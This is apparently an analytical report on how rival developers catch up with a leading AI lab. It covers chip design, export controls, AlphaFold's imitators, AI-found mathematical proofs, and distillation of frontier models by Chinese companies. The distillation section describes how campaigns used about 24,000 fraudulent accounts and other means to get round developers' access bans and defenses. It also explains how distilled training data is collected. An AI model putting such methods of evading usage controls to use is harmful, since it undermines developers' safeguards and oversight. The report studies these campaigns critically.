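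Later systems do more of the design. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that the second processor from QiMeng, a project to automate processor design, performed about as well as the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor from 2012. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout followed an academic model of a 7-nanometer process, so no factory could manufacture it without changes. Google's AlphaEvolve has simplified part of a TPU circuit. Goldie and Mirhoseini have left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design more fully. Some developers see a risk in selling this kind of help, and Anthropic limits what its models will do on accelerator design.

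AI designs may also be harder to learn from. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reported in December 2024 that it had used AI to design wireless chips with irregular shapes that no engineer would have drawn. Sengupta said the designs worked well but people could not really understand them. A follower could copy such a shape exactly, much as outsiders could copy the DES tables, without learning how to design the next one.

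### Knowledge in a design and chips for sale

If a contained AI's chip design became public, it would be most useful to companies that already design chips and can order them from TSMC. These include several of the leader's American rivals, none of which owns an advanced factory. The design would help Huawei less, because its manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can with its best process in 2026. A floorplan with 6 percent less wire does not make up for that difference. Epoch AI expects the ratio to persist through 2030.

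Design knowledge could still help Huawei more than this suggests. Its Ascend 950 does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI attributes the gap partly to the design of the arithmetic units and the paths that carry data to them. A contained AI might also find a way to get much more out of an old manufacturing process. Huawei already plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030, and a published method that made this work sooner would reduce the advantage that TSMC's factories give Nvidia.

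Buying the finished chip avoids all of these obstacles. The follower needs to know how to train a model, but nothing about lithography. If a follower with $1 billion can buy B300s at about $40,000 each, it gets 25,000 chips. Together they can do 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the Ascend 950s the same money would buy at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. The B300's advantage is smaller for work that depends mainly on moving data in and out of memory, where the two chips may offer about the same performance per dollar.

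If everyone can buy the better chip, the leader benefits too, so the ratio of its training compute to the follower's may not change. But *A*, the time the follower needs when it can use the leader's outputs, still falls, which leaves the leader fewer months for safety work.

The effect on a follower is largest where it cannot make good chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the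 2026 rate.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could hold chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips it could hold. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but by these estimates it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would not quite fill Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

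Chinese developers may have far more compute than Horinger suggests, though it is spread over many sites and users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, both more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The 2.7 million figure includes imported and smuggled chips and foreign cloud services as well as domestic production. Horinger is also not a good measure of what China can make, because most of its chips are 910Cs, the model in which analysts found Taiwanese processor dies and Korean memory.

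Export controls can slow this second kind of help because chips are physical objects that someone has to ship. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it would have to be enormous for Huawei to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Scarcity also limits buyers outside China. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A better design gets more computing out of each wafer but does not increase the number of wafers TSMC or SMIC can supply.

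The leader can also choose not to sell the chip. For years Google rented out its TPUs through its cloud service and kept the hardware in its own buildings. Customers can train models on the chips but cannot take them apart or resell them, and they lose access if Google closes their accounts. Google can also see roughly how much compute each customer uses, though a follower could spread a large training run over several suppliers.

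## Scientific results from AI: protein structures and mathematical proofs

Google can rent out its TPU chips while keeping them in its own buildings, but other scientists can do little with a result until they see it. Among AI-produced results, outsiders have had the best chance to learn from protein structures and mathematical proofs. Rivals have twice matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within months. Most of the proofs of autumn 2026 came from models that nobody outside the companies that built them could use.

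### AlphaFold 2 and its first followers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. At the conference that began on November 30, 2020, the organizers announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

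DeepMind gave a short talk about its method but published no paper or code at the time. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, started testing ideas from the talk. The group had learned, for example, that the network worked directly on lists of related protein sequences, passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances, and produced the atoms' positions itself instead of leaving that to a separate program. The group released its own system, RoseTTAFold, on June 15, 2021, six and a half months after the contest. RoseTTAFold performed better than every contest entry except AlphaFold 2. Training it took about four weeks on eight graphics chips.

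DeepMind had spent about two years redesigning AlphaFold after the previous contest. RoseTTAFold took a little over a quarter of that time, whereas Mansfield's average imitator took 70 percent as long as the original innovator. The difference is partly because RoseTTAFold was less accurate. Baker's group could also draw on more than twenty years of its own research on protein structure.

On July 15, 2021, DeepMind published the full method, code and trained weights for AlphaFold 2. A week later, it and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 365,000 predicted protein structures. A year after that, the database had more than 200 million.

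The code let others run AlphaFold 2 but not train it. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University wrote the missing training code and released its own trained version, OpenFold, in June 2022. OpenFold was about as accurate as the original. It took 11 months to produce, even though the group had a complete description of AlphaFold 2, while RoseTTAFold had taken less than seven months with only a talk to work from. OpenFold had to match the original much more closely, and the work was less urgent because anyone who only wanted predictions could already get them for free.

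### AlphaFold 3 behind a website

DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs and announced in *Nature* on May 8, 2024. The system predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Researchers could use it only through a website, which at first limited them to ten jobs a day and a short list of small molecules. For six months, AlphaFold 3 was fairly close to a contained AI in the sense used here, because its predictions left the company but its weights did not.

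However, the paper described the method in detail. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published the paper without code, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on November 11, 2024, and made the weights available to academics on request for non-commercial use.

By then others had rebuilt much of the system. The Chinese company Baidu released a version at the end of August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on September 9. A group at MIT released Boltz-1 on November 17, with its training code and a license that allowed commercial use. DeepMind had released its own code only six days earlier, so the MIT group could not have made much use of it.

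| Follower | Starting point | Time taken | Accuracy | Help from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2's contest result | 6.5 months | Lower than AlphaFold 2 | A short talk |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold 2's paper and code | 11 months | About equal | Full method, code and weights |
| Chai-1 | AlphaFold 3's paper | 4 months | About equal | Detailed paper and older predictions |
| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold 3's paper | 6 months | Close to AlphaFold 3 | Detailed paper and older predictions |

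PoseBusters tests whether a program places a small molecule within two angstroms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its measured position. Chai-1 succeeded 77 percent of the time and AlphaFold 3 76 percent. An independent system for the same kind of problem, which Baker's group published two months before AlphaFold 3, succeeded 42 percent of the time. This is some evidence about *U*, the unaided time, because it shows that a strong group working on the problem was still a long way behind.

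Chai Discovery may have taken longer than the four months. DeepMind had reported early results from the new AlphaFold in October 2023, with little detail about the method, so anyone who started then had more than ten months. Boltz-1's developers estimated that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training their own model.

### Predicted structures as training data

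A follower can train on predicted structures because they are examples of correct or nearly correct answers, even though they don't show how the predictor works. DeepMind did this first with its own system. It trained an early version of AlphaFold 2 on measured structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and kept the parts predicted with high confidence. It then trained a new network on about three predicted structures for every measured one, which made the final system somewhat more accurate.

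Other groups trained new networks on AlphaFold 2's predictions. In 2022 researchers at Meta trained one to do the reverse of AlphaFold 2's task, choosing a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given shape. They used measured structures and 12 million that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. Given the shapes of natural proteins it had not seen, the network recovered 51 percent of their amino acids, almost ten percentage points more than earlier methods. Boltz-1's training set included about 270,000 predicted structures. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 3 on AlphaFold 2's predictions, partly to stop it from predicting neat shapes for the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

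Anyone may use AlphaFold 2's database for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they give credit. The terms of the AlphaFold 3 website, however, forbade commercial use and the use of its predictions to train a similar system. The website's limit of ten jobs a day was probably a bigger obstacle than the license, since one account would have needed about 74 years to collect 270,000 structures. The training ban had little effect on Chai-1 and Boltz-1 because their developers could use the older predictions instead.

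### Outputs, method and public data

All of these systems depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured since the 1970s. It held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold 2 came out. At the archive's rough figure of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost $17 billion, which no follower could have paid. But anyone could already use the archive before 2020, and nobody had used it to make predictions this good. After the contest, people knew such predictions were possible and had some idea of how to make them.

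The published method, with the news that it worked, probably saved followers the most time, far more than the predictions did. RoseTTAFold came out before DeepMind opened its database of predictions, and OpenFold's developers found that a model trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, was nearly as accurate as one trained on the full set. Boltz-1 might have been somewhat less accurate without the predictions, but without the AlphaFold 3 paper it would have been a different system, probably released later.

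By 2026 AlphaFold 3 had several free competitors. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target, and AlQuraishi's group released a preview of OpenFold3 that October. But Peter Škrinjar and colleagues in Basel found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all did much worse on drug-like molecules that bind in ways unlike those in their training data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that a new internal system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest of these cases, but this time it published only the scores and not the method. Drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have begun training OpenFold3 jointly on their private structures. If further progress depends on such data, it will be harder for a model trained only on the public archive to catch up the way Chai-1 and Boltz-1 did.

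AlphaFold is also a narrow system. Its predictions help people build other tools for studying proteins, but a company could train a model on all 200 million of them and be no closer to a general AI. Training on proofs might help more, since a model that can find difficult proofs may also be good at other reasoning.

### What a reader can learn from a finished proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. According to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, the system solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

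A proof leaves out nearly everything someone would need to build the system that found it, including the training method, the amount of computing power and the failed attempts. Even the mathematics can be hard to extract from a proof. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told her husband that the AI's proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics."

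The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme case. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove it and released only the Lean code. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 17.4 million lines of code. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the proof's length at 60,000 pages when written out and thought most of it was probably unnecessary.

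Experts can sometimes work much faster. In a paper dated October 25, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. By October 28, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Learning the mathematics this quickly would not have helped them train a model that could produce such a refutation.

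The proofs could also serve as training data. Lean has checked them, so a follower could train on them without the risk of copying the leader's mistakes, which it would face with predicted structures. The Riemann proof alone is several times as long as the main public library of Lean mathematics. But a finished proof shows none of the search that produced it, and much of the skill is in deciding what to try next and when to give up. A follower can also have its own model attempt problems and use Lean, which is free, to check the answers. It would need the leader's proofs mainly as a supply of hard problems known to have solutions.

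A developer's announcement of a proof may reveal more than the proof itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day timeline of the eleven-day run in which Claude translated the proof of the theorem into Lean, with verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning. The excerpts show some of the search that the finished code leaves out, so a follower could learn more from them, page for page, than from the code.

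OpenAI revealed a good deal about its methods in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever "blow up," meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, some trying to prove that blowup never happens and others trying to find a case in which it does. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem, blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and occasionally shared each group's best ideas with the others.

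The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, and the whole effort took 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which would cost $3.9 million at an assumed price of $30 per million. A rival could learn from this that running many agents in parallel works, how to organize them, and roughly how much to budget. It would still need a comparable model, and OpenAI says only that its internal model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time.

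### Did OpenAI borrow the method?

The announcement also started an argument about where OpenAI got the idea. Alpöge had been working privately on these problems with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On August 15 they had shown blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, they announced this 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which also used an outside force.

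Buckmaster believed OpenAI had heard of his and Alpöge's progress and taken up their approach. According to Live Science, he wrote that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was working that way. He and Alpöge had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but he said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether it had used their data.

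OpenAI says it started on September 1, after hearing a rumor that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. At first it wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the August breakthrough could not have reached the model through those prompts, though the pair's earlier drafts might have reached it through older ones.

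The similarity is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, because both sides had read the same papers. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's strategy was closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the idea. OpenAI's agents had a saved copy of the internet and could have found the idea there. Their Euler result also differed because it needed no outside force. But OpenAI chose which groups of agents to support and which ideas to pass on, so a researcher who had heard a detail could have steered the agents without showing them anything. OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all the prompts. Seeing them would help settle whether anyone steered the agents, but not whether the model had trained on the pair's drafts.

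OpenAI's account is good evidence of a demonstration effect, even if nothing leaked. The rumor, which was partly wrong, prompted the company to try the Millennium problems that week. OpenAI thought that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing its own proof that they had solved the forced Euler problem. So even a mistaken report of success can prompt a follower to try. But the rumor may not have saved much time. OpenAI had begun training its new model on August 28 and had already seen its mathematical ability jump, so it would probably have tried the most famous open problems within weeks.

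### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic and OpenAI came even closer together in November, on a problem that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and a table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products to add or subtract. A shortcut gives the determinant of that table in only a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that no efficient shortcut exists for the permanent.

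VP contains the families of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that showing the permanent is outside VP proves that the two classes differ.

Anthropic posted its proof of VP≠VNP, the algebraic version of P≠NP, 3 hours and 47 minutes before OpenAI posted its own, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's came with about 440,000. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited an internal research version of Claude.

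The proofs reach the same conclusion with different bounds. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic showed that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's bound is weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power of *n*, written *n*<sup>k</sup>, equals exp(*k* log *n*), so any exponent on log *n* above 1 is enough to prove the conjecture. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a first impression that the methods look similar. Both compress the problem in some way and end with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

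OpenAI almost certainly did not work from Anthropic's published paper. It had needed 17 hours just to put its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, though its tools had probably improved since then. Someone copying the paper would also have had little reason to end up with a weaker bound. An earlier leak or rumor is harder to rule out. The gap between the releases is also weak evidence of when each company found its proof, since a company with a finished proof has a strong incentive to publish as soon as a rival does.

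Equal ability is the simplest explanation for this pair, and for several others. The order was reversed in October with the exponential-time hypothesis, when OpenAI published first and Anthropic followed with its own paper. If one company were regularly copying the other, the same one would probably come second each time. Earlier in 2026, after OpenAI disproved a conjecture about distances between points, Alpöge gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Claude solved it too, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. Knowing that the conjecture was false could have helped, but the model already had the ability to disprove it.

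Two outside teams produced a similar coincidence on July 23, when they posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that both teams had started from the same talk and used the same AI model, which found the central idea for each. According to Scientific American, the teams learned of the overlap only that day, when one author sent the proof to a friend whose adviser was on the other team. Neither team had to copy the other, because both had asked the same AI model the same question.

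A developer further behind would have gained much less from this. It could read both proofs of VP ≠ VNP and learn that a strong enough model can find one, but the proofs would not show it how to train that model. Researchers can get results from a strong model without building one. The same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect points in a network. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public.

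## Training a new model on another model's answers

A customer with access to the model can ask it millions of questions of their choosing and train another model on the answers, whereas someone who reads a finished proof gets only what the developer chose to publish. Training on the answers is called distillation, and it is the most direct way for a contained AI's outputs to end up in a follower's system. In 2026 American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale. There is fairly good evidence that they did, but much less evidence of how much it helped them.

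### From prompts to a trained model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual terms. The model that supplies the answers is the "teacher," and the model that learns from them is the "student." The follower starts by writing or collecting prompts, the questions and tasks it will give the teacher. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing its prompts. For example, a follower that wants its model to get better at programming would ask the teacher to write programs.

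The follower then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the final number. Finally it fine-tunes the student, which means giving an already trained model some further training on a smaller set of examples. The training program shows the student a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub>, it tries to reduce

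*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually used. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.99 adds only 0.01, so most of the adjustment comes from places where the teacher's answer surprised the student.

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" 60 percent, "therefore" 30 percent and "hence" 10 percent, the student learns all three figures, while a customer sees only the word that came out. Companies selling access do not expose the information this method needs, as Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects'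 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so outsiders have to learn from the text alone.

Answers are much more useful for training if they include the working. Suppose the question is how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7. The answer "128" gives the new model one number to memorize. A worked answer adds that there are 142 multiples of 7 up to 999, that 14 of them are below 100, and that 142 − 14 = 128. Each step is small enough for the new model to learn to predict, and the same steps work for other numbers. Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) by training small models on a large model's explanations as well as its answers. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a small model trained this way on an eighth of the examples did better than one trained on all of them with answers alone.

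Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and their developers now usually hide most of this reasoning from customers. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

### Imitating style and imitating ability

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a low-cost example of distillation. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had an OpenAI model expand these into 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them. The answers cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In a blind comparison by the project's own members, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

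Two months later Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed why such comparisons were misleading. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The imitators copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and raters often missed that the content was wrong. More imitation data hardly helped, but a larger base model helped a lot. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its advantage by training a powerful base model.

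Results were very different in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to fine-tune six smaller models that other companies had published. The best known, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent.

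DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model without a stronger model's answers, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47 percent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between learning from a stronger model and learning alone, and for a model of this size, the stronger model's answers helped far more. But DeepSeek had unlimited access to its own model's full reasoning, which an outside customer wouldn't have.

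A Stanford-led group soon showed that far fewer examples could be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues gathered 59,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these for 26 minutes using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $21, not counting the work of collecting and choosing the questions. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 of 30 to 15, or to 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, barely more than the 15 from training on the selected 1,000.

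The test had only thirty problems, and they had been online since early 2024, so the base model could have seen some of them. But scores also rose on two larger tests, one of mathematics and one of graduate-level science.

These results are more consistent with Gudibande's than they seem. The s1 researchers suspected that Qwen2.5's original training had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples mainly taught it to use the ability it had. LLaMA in 2023 had much less of that ability. Distillation can therefore be extremely cheap for a follower that already has a strong base model, but the $21 doesn't include the cost of getting one.

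### What American companies reported in February 2026

Just Security recounts that in 2024, before R1 was released, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed had ties to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. When R1 came out, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but the public saw little of it.

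According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI told US lawmakers on February 12, 2026, that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found ways around OpenAI's defenses. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Eleven days later, Anthropic published the most specific figures so far in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, evading its ban on commercial use from China.

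| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had matched account data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is fairly good evidence that MiniMax valued the newest model's answers, but not that those answers made much difference to its own model.

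Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In its post, Anthropic argues that much of China's rapid progress came from American models, and that people have wrongly taken this progress as proof that the limits don't work. But we can't tell from a count of exchanges how much of the progress came from those models.

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had about 20 billion, so this could noticeably improve a model. At an assumed price of $10 per million, that many tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. The two companies also got the use of Anthropic's chips, which did the computing that produced the answers. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and thinks it is much easier for a Chinese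 company to get access to a banned model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. That is probably right, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own and so had less to gain from another model's answers. The number of exchanges alone doesn't prove it, since s1 gained a lot from a thousand examples. Anthropic also counted only the traffic it noticed on its own models.

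### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government made broader accusations. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups, mostly based in China, of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander," 4o4 AI reported in *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft, China says it's slander*.

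On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

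The section on DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. It lists twelve American models as ones DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its general model V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after both releases.

| American model on the list | Release | First version of V3 or R1 that could have used it |
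|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025, at the earliest |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
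| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," are not the names of any models OpenAI released. They may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" loosely for all of DeepSeek's later versions, in which case most of the list is possible. But they describe R1 as "released in early 2025," and three of the listed models came out in August or September. R1 became famous for its January version, which cannot have learned from Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or Grok 4. It could have learned from GPT-4o or from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in 2024. People mostly suspected o1 at the time, but it is not on the list.

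DeepSeek has denied part of this. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' AI. DeepSeek had also published how it trained R1, and others have used similar methods successfully.

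Other parts of the advisory are careless too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model under its official name and its nickname. OpenAI released another, GPT-oss-20b, as an open-weight model under a license that lets anyone train on its answers. The agencies also list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, although MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro for a later version of M2.

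These mistakes do not prove that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic had independently described three of them in February, and the agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. The larger problem for judging the effect on the lag is that the advisory barely measures how much the companies benefited. It contains no test scores with and without the distilled data and no estimate of months saved, only a statement that the companies saw "significantly shorter" development times.

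The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek said in its V3 report that it covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The agencies do not say how much the distilled data would have added to it.

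### Did Kimi K3 have time to learn from Claude Fable 5?

The most contested claim concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models so far. Developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that on the broader tests that Moonshot published, K3 was generally ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time.

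On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a joking reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS."
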